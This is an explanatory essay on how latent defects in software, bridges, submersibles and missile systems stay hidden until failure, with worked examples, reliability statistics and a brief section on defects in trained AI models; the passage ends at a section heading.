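# How engineering defects stay hidden until catastrophe, and whether trained AI systems hide them in the same ways

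## What is a latent defect, and what must happen before anyone finds it?

A car's spare tyre can lose its air over a year or two in the boot, and the driver will not know until another tyre bursts. The flat spare is a latent defect, which is a flaw in a system that has not yet caused a failure anyone has recognised. Bridges, aircraft, computer programs and organisations also have latent defects, sometimes for decades, and investigators may find them only after people have died. Engineers have fairly exact terms for what happens between the flaw and the disaster, and many of these terms come from computing.

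### Fault, error and failure

In the spare tyre, the fault is a leaking valve. The leak causes low pressure, which is the error, or wrong internal state. The failure occurs when a driver fits the spare at the roadside and it cannot support the car.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault for computing systems. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The cause is "adjudged" because somebody has to decide where the explanation stops. One investigator may blame the valve and another the garage that never checked it, and both can be right.

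Software testers use a narrower version. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026) defines a fault as a static defect in the source code, an error as the incorrect internal state that results when the program runs the faulty code, and a failure as incorrect behaviour visible from outside. Her course avoids the word "bug", which people use for all three.

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and they note that most internal faults alternate between dormant and active states. They call an error latent when it is present but undetected. The term "latent defect" covers both dormant faults and latent errors, as well as a case their vocabulary does not single out, in which the system has already failed, perhaps several times, and nobody has understood what they were seeing.

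### Four conditions from software testing

A faulty program often gives the right answer, and Morell and Hamlet (1981), in *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs*, use two conditions to explain why. A "creation condition" guarantees that a wrong statement affects the computation, and a "propagation condition" guarantees that the effect reaches the output. They used these conditions to work out what a passed test proves. If both hold for a suspected mistake and the output is still correct, the program cannot contain that mistake, but if either fails, the correct output is no evidence against it.

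Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, a dissertation that Morell supervised, put the matter as three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a program to fail. The names took longer to settle. According to Offutt, Alexander and colleagues (2001), in *A Fault Model for Subtype Inheritance and Polymorphism*, Morell wrote of execution, infection and propagation, while Offutt wrote of reachability, sufficiency and necessity; they kept the most descriptive word for each. Later work added revealability, a step that Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, credit to Li and Offutt. The list now runs:

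1. Reachability: the program runs the faulty code.
2. Infection: running it puts the program into a wrong internal state.
3. Propagation: the wrong state makes some output or final state wrong.
4. Revealability: the tester looks at a part of the result that is wrong.

A small program from Morell and Hamlet shows how each condition can fail. It should return the larger of two numbers, a and b:

```
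if a > b
then max := a
else max := -a
```

The last line is the fault. It should read `max := b`.

With a = 3 and b = 1, the program takes the second line and never reaches the fault. With a = −1 and b = 1, it reaches the fault, but −a happens to equal b, so the stored value is correct and there is no infection. A tester who tries (1, −1) and (−1, 1) runs every statement and every path through the program and gets two correct answers. Yet the program returns a wrong maximum for 220 of the 441 pairs of whole numbers from −10 to 10.

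Suppose a flood-warning system uses these lines to find the higher of two river levels, and prints a warning only if the result exceeds 100. Levels of 2 and 5 give −2 where the program should have 5. The state is wrong, but the error does not propagate, because −2 and 5 are both below 100 and the system correctly prints nothing. Levels of 50 and 120 give −50, and this time the system fails to print a warning when it should. A tester who checks only that the program finished without crashing will still record a pass, which is a failure of revealability.

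An error can also be present on every run but do harm on only a few. Praphamontripong gives the example of a short routine that is meant to count the zeros in a list but always starts at the second entry, which is the wrong position for any list. It still returns the correct count of one for the list 4, 6, 0. The total is wrong only when the first entry is zero.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, looked for the places in a program where faults are most likely to go undetected, and gave an example for each of his three conditions. The first is a line that the program rarely executes. The second is a line that takes the remainder of x after division by 10,000,000, when x is almost always a positive number below 100, so many wrong constants would still almost always give the right value. In the third, the program outputs x times y and y is almost always zero, so a wrong x rarely changes the output. To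 estimate how likely a fault at a given place is to go undetected, his method plants small faults there and counts how often the program's internal state changes, then alters the internal state directly and counts how often the output changes. He proposed using such estimates to predict whether tests are likely to uncover a fault.

Because every condition must hold, the chances multiply, each one taken on the assumption that the earlier conditions are met:

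P(observed failure) = P(reach) × P(infect) × P(propagate) × P(reveal)

Suppose one input in a thousand reaches a fault. The fault corrupts the state a tenth of the time, half of the corrupted states affect the output, and the tester checks the relevant output half the time. The tester will then notice the fault on one run in 40,000. None of the last three rates is extreme, but together they mean that the tester notices the fault only once for every forty times it executes.

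### Where real programs lose the evidence

To measure the chain, Du and colleagues made more than 43,000 small deliberate changes to ten open-source projects, one at a time, and followed the effects through 1.1 million test runs. Once a test had executed the altered code, the program's state became wrong in 64.3% to 94.1% of cases. When the state was wrong, the error lasted to the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6% of cases. The noticeable drop came at the last step, when tests did not check wrong results that were available to them. Of the changes that no test caught, between 18.5% and 89.4% were potentially detectable from evidence that the existing tests had already produced.

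In their worked example, a one-character change to a subscription service's code, from "less than" to "less than or equal to", makes the program cancel a customer's membership just after taking the last of the customer's money. The test checks that the payment went through and that the balance is zero. It passes because both are true and nobody thought to check whether the customer was still a member.

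The rates for faults in finished products are probably much lower than these percentages. The changes planted in this study were a random sample of possible mistakes, and many of them stopped the run with an uncaught exception, which is easy to notice. Faults that remain after years of testing are the ones that testing missed. Avižienis and colleagues describe most of those in large and complex software as "elusive", meaning that they need rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. The warning about the last step still applies to these faults, and the experiments in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017) support it. Checking only for crashes was ineffective at revealing failures, whereas checking part of the output state revealed nearly as many as checking all of it.

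### A fifth condition: someone reads the sign and acts

The last of the four conditions is that the tester observes a wrong result. This is reasonable for a program under test, since the tester knows the expected result in advance and counts a mismatch as a failed test. Outside the laboratory, people often have no expected result to compare with. A rust stain or a complaint from the night shift may be caused by a serious fault or by something harmless. The operator of the flood-warning system might notice that no warning came at a level of 120 and blame a bad river gauge.

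Detection therefore needs a fifth condition, response, which means that someone reads the sign correctly and acts on it. This condition is this reference's own addition to the four-condition model, as is the extension of the whole chain from programs to bridges and organisations. The literature hints at the need for response. Avižienis and colleagues grant that failures "can be subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise one only through its consequences. Johnson-Matthews (2024), in *Introduction to Software Testing*, treats evaluating test results as a separate activity that is harder than it seems and requires extensive knowledge of the field.

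On a bridge, reachability means that a load or the weather acts on the weak part. Infection means that the part cracks, bends or thins. Propagation means that the whole bridge behaves differently, by sagging or, at worst, falling. Revealability depends on whether an inspector looks in the right place, and response depends on whether somebody then closes the road. In an organisation, the fault might be a rule that assigns nobody to a safety check. The error would then be that nobody does the check, and the failure would be that an unsafe product goes on sale.

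Software faults are an imperfect match for structural ones because steel degrades, whereas "software does not degrade," as lecture slides from George Mason University put it. A fault in a program is complete when the programmer types it, while damage in a bridge may grow for thirty years. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Avižienis and colleagues classify physical deterioration as a fault and also describe "software aging", in which a running program accumulates unreleased memory or rounding errors until it slows down or stops.

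An engineer can also find the fault or the error without waiting for a failure, by reading the code or X-raying a weld. For a bridge, this is the only acceptable way, because the first failure may be the collapse. But inspection still depends on the last two conditions.

### Six mechanisms

Each of the following mechanisms keeps a defect hidden by blocking one or more of the five conditions.

| Mechanism | Condition it blocks | Example |
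|---|---|---|
| Slow damage | Propagation, while the weakened part can still carry its load | A crack in an aircraft's skin that lengthens slightly with each flight |
| Rare triggers | Reachability or infection | A flaw in the video software FFmpeg that survived years of testing |
| Masking by redundancy | Propagation, because a backup supplies the right result | A standby pump that takes over without setting off an alarm |
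| Use outside the tested range | Reachability during testing, because no test applies the input that matters | A bridge design stretched to a longer span than anyone has built |
| Misread warnings | Response | A recurring leak that engineers log as normal wear |
| Latent organisational conditions | Any of the five, often revealability and response | A maintenance budget that pays for half the necessary inspections |

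Slow damage and masking block the same condition in different ways. Slow damage gradually uses up a part's spare strength, while masking means that something else does the part's work. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a "possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", so the service can stay perfect while the number of working backups falls to zero. The organisational row differs in kind from the others. It draws on the psychologist James Reason's term "latent conditions", meaning weaknesses that earlier design or management decisions build into a system. These weaknesses usually do harm by making another mechanism more likely.

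Several mechanisms can contribute to one accident. Imagine a pumping station whose main pump corrodes for years. When it stops, the standby pump takes over and the streets stay dry. An amber light comes on at the control panel, but the operators ignore it because it also comes on during routine tests. The manager has cut the yearly inspection. Then a storm brings more water than the standby pump has ever had to move, and the streets flood. An inquiry could truthfully name the cause as corrosion, the standby pump masking the failure, a misread warning, a management decision or an untested load, and removing any one of these might have prevented the flood. Avižienis and colleagues report that later examination often traces system failures to several coexisting faults.

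Faults can hide each other. Voas points out that removing a fault sometimes raises a program's failure rate. If a thermometer reads five degrees low and its alarm is also set five degrees too low, the alarm still goes off at the right temperature. Repairing only the thermometer makes the alarm go off too early.

### What "defect" means in a trained AI model

A trained model is an AI system whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A large language model may have many billions of these weights. Training adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then shapes the model's conduct through fine-tuning on examples of good answers and learning from ratings that people or other AI systems give its output. Developers may also add safeguards outside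 the weights, such as filters and monitors, to block or flag bad inputs and outputs. The program that runs the model can have ordinary faults, but even when it has none, the model may still give dangerous advice when a question takes a certain form. In that case there is no wrong line of code to find, and there is no specification for what any single weight should be. The defect is a tendency to behave badly in some circumstances, and it can go unseen for years, just as a glass can sit on a shelf for years without showing that it would shatter if struck. Developers who discover such a tendency have to train the model further or add a safeguard, which stops the behaviour from reaching the user but leaves the tendency in the model.

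## How does damage grow without being noticed?

A steel bar that can easily carry a load once may break under the same load after a million repetitions. Each repetition stretches the metal at the tip of a tiny flaw and lengthens the crack there by far less than the width of a hair. Engineers call this fatigue. The bar still carries its load, so the error, here the crack, does not propagate to anything a driver or passenger would notice. Once the crack reaches a certain length, it runs through the rest of the bar almost instantly.

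### How a crack grows

A load pulls hardest on the metal at the tip of a crack, and engineers measure the strength of that pull by a quantity called stress intensity, K. Total Materia, a materials database, gives this formula for a small crack running in from the edge of a large plate:

ΔK = 1.12 Δσ √(πa)

Here a is the crack length, Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in one loading cycle, and ΔK is the resulting range of stress intensity. The same load produces a greater stress intensity at the tip of a longer crack. If the crack becomes four times as long, ΔK doubles.

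Every material also has a fracture toughness, K_IC, which is the stress intensity at which a crack stops creeping and breaks the part. This gives the critical crack size:

a_c = (1/π) × (K_IC / 1.12σ_max)²

where σ_max is the highest stress in the cycle. For example, a steel with a toughness of 50 MPa√m (the usual unit) and a peak stress of 160 MPa will break when an edge crack is about 25 mm long. With half the toughness it will break at about 6 mm, because the toughness is squared.

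The Paris law, which takes its name from the engineer Paul Paris, describes how fast the crack gets there:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left side is the growth in length per cycle. Engineers find the constants C and m by cracking samples of the material in a laboratory, and m is about 3 for many steels. With m = 3 and a constant stress range, the growth per cycle is proportional to a^1.5, so a 25 mm crack grows 125 times as fast as a 1 mm crack.

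Integrating the law gives the number of cycles that the crack needs to grow from one length to another. With m = 3, this number is proportional to 1/√(starting length) − 1/√(final length). Suppose that a crack starts at 1 mm and the part breaks at 25 mm. The share of its cycles that the crack has used by the time it reaches 5 mm is:

(1 − 1/√5) / (1 − 1/√25) = 0.553 / 0.8 = 69%

The stress range and C cancel out, so the answer is the same for heavily and lightly loaded parts if the starting and final lengths are the same.

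| Crack length | Share of cycles used |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0% |
| 2.8 mm | 50% |
| 5 mm | 69% |
| 12.8 mm | 90% |
| 20 mm | 97% |
| 25 mm | 100% |

Suppose this part belongs to an aircraft, each flight is one cycle, and the part will break after 100,000 flights. The inspectors' equipment cannot detect cracks shorter than 5 mm. They inspect the part at flight 65,000, when the crack is 4.3 mm long, and find nothing. If they come back 40,000 flights later, the part will already have broken.

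If an inspection finds nothing, any crack is shorter than 5 mm and at least 31,000 flights remain, so the next inspection has to happen before those run out. With equipment that could detect a 2 mm crack, a clean inspection would leave about 63,000 flights. Fatigue destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954, and aircraft engineers later built calculations of this kind into damage-tolerant design, in which they assume that cracks already exist and schedule inspections to catch them.

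### The Silver Bridge

The Silver Bridge carried a highway over the Ohio River between Point Pleasant, West Virginia, and Kanauga, Ohio. At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, after 40 years of use, the whole bridge fell in about a minute. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, the collapse killed 46 people and injured nine, and 31 of the 37 vehicles on the bridge fell with it.

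The bridge hung from chains of steel eyebars instead of wire cables. An eyebar is a long bar with a hole, or eye, at each end, and a pin through the eyes joins one pair of bars to the next. The break began in the lower half of one eye of bar 330, near the tower on the Ohio side. Bennett and Mindlin (1973), in *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge*, concluded that a corrosion crack there was an eighth of an inch (about 3 mm) deep. Because the local stress was high and the steel had low toughness, that was enough to start a fracture across the rest of the lower half of the eye, which had a cross-section of 16 square inches.

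The Open University's *The Failure of Eyebar 330* attributes this bar's vulnerability to high stresses left inside it by manufacturing, water that could collect at the bottom of the eye, and steel that became more brittle in the cold. The temperature that evening was near freezing.

Cold lowers toughness, which leaves inspectors less time to find a crack. In the worked example above, halving the toughness cuts the critical length from 25 mm to about 6 mm. The part's total life falls by only a quarter, but the time between a visible 5 mm crack and fracture falls by four fifths, from 31,000 flights to about 6,000. The 3 mm crack in eyebar 330 would have been too short for the inspectors in the example to see.

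The bridge's inspectors could not see the crack because it was inside the joint, and the NTSB found that no inspection method of the time could have detected it without taking the joint apart. The designers had no reason to plan for such a crack, because engineers in 1927 did not know that stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue, the two processes that the NTSB held jointly responsible, could occur in this kind of steel in ordinary country air. Stress corrosion can lengthen a crack even under a steady load, so counting vehicles and applying the Paris law would not have predicted when the break would happen.

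Each link in the chain had two eyebars side by side, but neither could take over if the other broke. When eyebar 330 broke, its partner slipped off the pin and the chain separated. The towers stood on rocker seats that let them tilt, so they depended on the chains to hold them upright. The investigators' interim report, quoted in Structure magazine's *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)*, called total collapse "a certainty" once the north chain had parted. With a second load path, or route for the weight to reach the ground, the bridge might have sagged or lost a section and given people some warning.

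### The Titan submersible

OceanGate built the submersible Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 its hull imploded on the way down, killing all five people aboard. The main part of the hull was a cylinder of carbon fibre and resin, with a wall made of five one-inch layers joined with adhesive. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) reports that offcuts from the cylinder contained wrinkles, pores and gaps in the adhesive.

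Titan had reached the depth of the wreck, about 3,840 metres, 13 times in 2021 and 2022. It imploded at about 3,363 metres, a depth it had passed safely on all those dives, and the NTSB inferred that the hull had weakened. OceanGate had no way to predict how fast the hull would weaken. The company had never tested a hull made this way to failure or worked out how many dives one would survive. When a contractor asked about fatigue modelling, OceanGate replied that its acoustic monitoring system would detect damage as it happened, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*.

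That system used microphones inside the hull to pick up the sound of breaking fibres. Strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed under pressure. On 15 July 2022, as Titan came up from its 80th dive, the people inside and the crew of a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The instruments recorded a burst of noise and a sudden jump in strain at about the same time.

A sound hull deforms in proportion to the pressure, so a graph of strain against depth is a straight line. The NTSB drew this graph for the dives of July 2022 and found straight lines up to and including dive 80. On dives 81, 82 and 83, the lines from some gauges were bent in the first 500 metres and straight below that. The NTSB attributes this to layers of the hull separating. Near the surface these layers responded differently to the pressure, and at greater depths they behaved much like an intact wall, presumably because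 the water pressed them together.

OceanGate had the same readings, but it plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. Averaging over a whole dive could also hide the change. The Canadian investigators compared readings from one gauge at the top of the cylinder on two dives, one in August 2021 and the other in July 2022, four days after the bang. The slope of strain against depth over the whole dive was nearly identical on both. But between 10 and 300 metres, the slope was 21% steeper than the whole-dive figure on the first dive and 98% steeper on the second.

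The acoustic alarm did not reveal the damage either. It counted loud cracking sounds, and according to OceanGate's last director of engineering, it showed a yellow warning at 30 and a red one at 50, which required the pilot to abandon the dive. The count reset to zero after every dive and left out anything that happened at the surface. OceanGate had based the thresholds on tests of earlier hulls and scale models, which it had made by different methods from the new hull. It expected the new hull to grow gradually noisier until it sounded like the earlier ones, and planned to retire it then. The hull never made enough noise after dive 80 to set off a warning.

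The US Coast Guard published its own findings in August 2025, which are quoted in WorldPorts' *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely Preventable*. Its investigators wrote that OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, attributed the bang to the submersible shifting in its frame. He ordered no further investigation. According to the NTSB, he told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Titan reached the wreck twice more that month.

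The hull then spent part of a Canadian winter uncovered in a car park. In earlier years a ship had carried it on deck, but in 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 nautical miles through open sea. The NTSB concluded that the hull suffered further damage after dive 82. Water freezing inside the hull or battering during the tow could have caused that damage, but OceanGate had studied neither. The implosion destroyed the data from the last dive.

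The NTSB describes one sudden separation at dive 80 and later damage of unknown origin, while the Canadian board thinks damage to the hull probably accumulated on each dive. The NTSB has stronger evidence for a sudden change in July 2022, because it had complete data from three dives in the two weeks before the bang. The Canadian board had no usable strain data between August 2021 and the day of the bang, and it said it could not determine whether the event caused the bent lines. Its figure of 21% for August 2021 could reflect some earlier damage or a gauge that was never quite accurate. If the NTSB is right, a smooth growth curve like the one in the table would have predicted the damage to this hull poorly.

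### The Patriot clock

Software aging can be just as hard to notice. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American army barracks and killed 28 people. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, explains how a slowly growing rounding error contributed to the failure.

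The Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number off. The result was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second that the system had been running. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second:

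3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After first detecting a missile, the radar searched for it only within the range gate, a limited area around its predicted position. A Scud travels at about five times the speed of sound, so a small error in time moved the range gate a long way.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
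| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, a target would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and it never fired at the Scud.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place. Each restart set the clock back to zero, so the error stayed small with such use. In the Gulf War, crews kept the batteries in fixed positions, and some left them running for days.

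On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Its officials knew that the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. Unlike a crack, this error grew at a constant rate, so the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours. The General Accounting Office found that Army officials had not used the data to work this out. They assumed that American crews did not run their batteries for that long. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but did not say how long. They had already corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

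### How to catch it in time, and when that fails

Engineers usually guard against cracks by scheduling inspections according to how fast a crack grows. A common rule in aircraft design is that the interval between inspections should be no more than half the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size, so that inspectors who miss it once have a second chance to find it. In the worked example, this means inspecting every 15,500 flights.

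The rule depends on a good estimate of the growth rate, which is often hard to get. The Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1998) lists reasons why predictions of fatigue life go wrong: loads vary in service, surrounding chemicals change the growth rate, short cracks behave differently from long ones, and nobody can predict how long a crack will take to start. With m = 3, a stress range just 10% higher than the designer assumed shortens the life by a quarter, even before allowing for the smaller critical crack size. Investigators found fatigue cracks in the engine mount of UPS Flight 2976, a cargo jet that crashed in 2025, so the problem extends beyond old bridges and experimental submersibles.

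The rule also works only if inspectors can reach a crack and see it before it becomes critical, and on the Silver Bridge they could do neither. Titan's hull was so thick that it weakened ultrasound signals, and a coating and outer shell covered its surface. A schedule based on the number of dives would also have missed any damage from freezing or towing.

Restarting a program quickly clears errors that have built up while it was running. A Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds to restart, and restarting it every eight hours would have kept the clock error below 0.03 seconds. The nearest equivalent for a structure is replacing a part after a fixed number of cycles, whether or not anyone has found a crack. But a restart leaves the fault in the code, and somebody has to know how often to restart. Frequent restarts can also hide the fault, because the error never grows large enough to notice. To find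 the fault, someone has to record the system's behaviour over a long run. American commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and the Army learned of the drift from their data.

Continuous monitoring should in principle catch damage that grows at an irregular rate, and OceanGate had some reason to trust it. In 2020 the company stopped a pressure test on a scale model at 2,500 metres because the sensors showed that the model was about to fail. However, the full-size hull was built differently, and nobody knew what it would sound like before it failed. Sensors can also stop working without anyone realising. On Titan, a dead microphone showed no data, just as a working one would in a quiet hull. Three of the eight microphones registered no cracking on any of the 2022 dives that the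 NTSB reviewed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada adds that OceanGate could not reach 12 of the 16 strain gauges without taking the submersible apart.

Comparing a structure's latest measurements with its earlier ones avoids part of this difficulty, because nobody has to know in advance what failure will look like. The NTSB did this when it plotted the strain readings from dive 81 over those from dive 75. OceanGate could have drawn the same graph as soon as dive 81 ended, 11 months before the implosion.

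## Why do tests miss faults that need rare conditions?

Unlike a crack, which grows with use, a fault in a program can stay unchanged for years and have no effect until a particular input triggers it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found such a fault in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. The mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned it into a security hole. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), every human reviewer had missed it since then, as had every fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program millions of randomly generated files and checks for crashes.

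### Running the code without triggering the fault

The fault was in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of each block's slice number. At the start, it fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice yet".

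A real video has a handful of slices per frame, so the slice numbers never come near the marker. But FFmpeg set no upper limit on slice numbers. If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535, which is the same as the marker. FFmpeg may then compare that number with the entry for a neighbouring block that does not exist and find a match. It treats the missing block as real, writes outside its reserved memory, and crashes.

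Tests reached this fault all the time, because FFmpeg makes the same comparison for ordinary videos. A record of which lines the tests had run would have shown the faulty line as tested. The tests didn't meet the infection condition, because the comparison gives the right answer unless a slice has the marker's number. The trigger, meaning the input or combination of circumstances that turns a fault into an error, was the number of slices.

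Random testing had little chance of producing that trigger. A well-formed frame would need at least one block per slice, or at least 16.8 million pixels, about twice as many as a 4K television shows. A fuzzer that produced 30,000 slices would have recorded nothing unusual, so its operators would have had no reason to try more.

Carlini and colleagues also describe a fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in which the dangerous step almost never ran. The fault dated from 1998, when the developers added a feature that lets a computer tell a sender exactly which parts of a transmission have arrived. The sender keeps a list of gaps, the stretches of data that the receiver has not yet confirmed. If a single message closed the only gap and also opened a new one at the end, OpenBSD would try to attach the new gap to an empty list and crash.

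To do both, the range of data confirmed in the message had to begin at or before the start of the gap and also after the last byte already confirmed. That should be impossible, because the gap comes before the last confirmed byte. But byte numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, and OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way around this circle.

Suppose that, on a 12-hour clock, the gap starts at 1:00 and the last confirmed byte is at 2:00. Measured the shorter way round, 7:30 is five and a half hours before 1:00 and five and a half hours after 2:00, so it passes both tests by counting as before the gap and after the last confirmed byte. Real traffic never jumps halfway round the circle, but an attacker could force such a jump because OpenBSD checked where each confirmed range ended and not where it began. This missing check was usually harmless by itself,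 but the crash could not be triggered without it. Together, the two faults let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered connections over TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers around the world crashed after an update from the security company CrowdStrike. The trigger was an ordinary setting that nobody had used before.

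CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the company's sensor, a program on each customer's computer that looks for signs of attack by comparing activity on the machine with a set of patterns. The company sends new patterns in small updates that don't change the sensor's code. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

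The mismatch did no harm for five months. In every test and every earlier release, field 21 held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read a 21st value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in field 21. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

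Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in field 21. A stress test used a pattern that matched any value. CrowdStrike also ran every new pattern through a validation program, but the program relied on the definition of the pattern type, which listed 21 values. The company did not release the patterns in stages, so it could not stop the rollout after crashes in a small first group of customers.

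One test for each field, with a specific criterion in place of the wildcard, would have found this fault, and CrowdStrike now requires such tests. The trigger was rare only because nobody had tried it. Once the update arrived, a sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it the relevant kind of notification.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a program passes n tests in a row, and that each test had the same chance p of failing. The chance of n passes is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a run of luck is hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

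(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, after 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say that the rate is below 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The rule also applies to operating hours. To show that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, testers need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

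Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe that target as the most commonly quoted limit for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. The requirement formally excludes software faults, which they thought unreasonable. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft probably has many critical systems.

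NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

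Butler and Finelli also considered a method in which testers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They applied it to data from six experimental programs. Finding just the last fault that kept each program from meeting the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should expect after a clean test. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

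t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion. A tester may have good reasons to expect more of the program before testing it, but any extra confidence then comes almost entirely from those reasons rather than from the test. In one example, a tester who runs a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million more must practically believe before the test that it will last that long.

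The outlook is better for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for a failure when each test takes a tenth of a second, with the same one in a billion target for ten hours of use:

| Inputs the system receives in service | Average test time before a failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
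| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

This did not reassure them much, because flight controls process at least ten inputs a second and slower systems usually need more time for each test. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) is more hopeful. It argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

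By 2011, faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out that the main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They still thought some requirements were too strict to verify with such tests. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor, for example, had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier. By the 3/n rule, verifying this would take three billion simulated emergencies without a failure.

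These calculations assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. CrowdStrike's five months without a failure were good evidence about patterns with a wildcard in field 21, but no evidence about the pattern it released on 19 July. Testers of AI models have the same problem with rare behaviours, because users may ask things that no tester thought of.

### Many faults, each of them very rare

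Testing and repairing a program brings smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give figures from tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run it for 6,380 units of time, and they could expect it to run another 289 before failing again. By the 130th failure, they had run it almost 12 times as long, but the expected time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and the testers remove them. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing one improves the program less.

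The best-known evidence of how rarely the remaining faults can cause errors is the IBM software data that Adams published in 1984. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in these large systems caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such estimates are scarce because most collections of fault reports do not record how much people used the software. Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that Adams had this information because IBM charged customers by machine use.

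A single customer will probably never see a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running. But if 10,000 machines run the software continuously, the fault will appear about twice a year among them. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail on a single machine about once in five years. Testers could remove hundreds of these faults, at great expense, and the program would still fail about once in ten years.

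Repairs are also risky, because a bad one can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce a program's reliability. A company might reasonably leave a very rare fault alone if only chance could trigger it.

Normal traffic might not crash an OpenBSD machine in a million years, but an attacker who knows about the fault can crash it every few minutes. Security faults should therefore be judged by how hard the trigger is to discover, and its frequency in ordinary use is a poor guide to that.

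### How many conditions have to combine?

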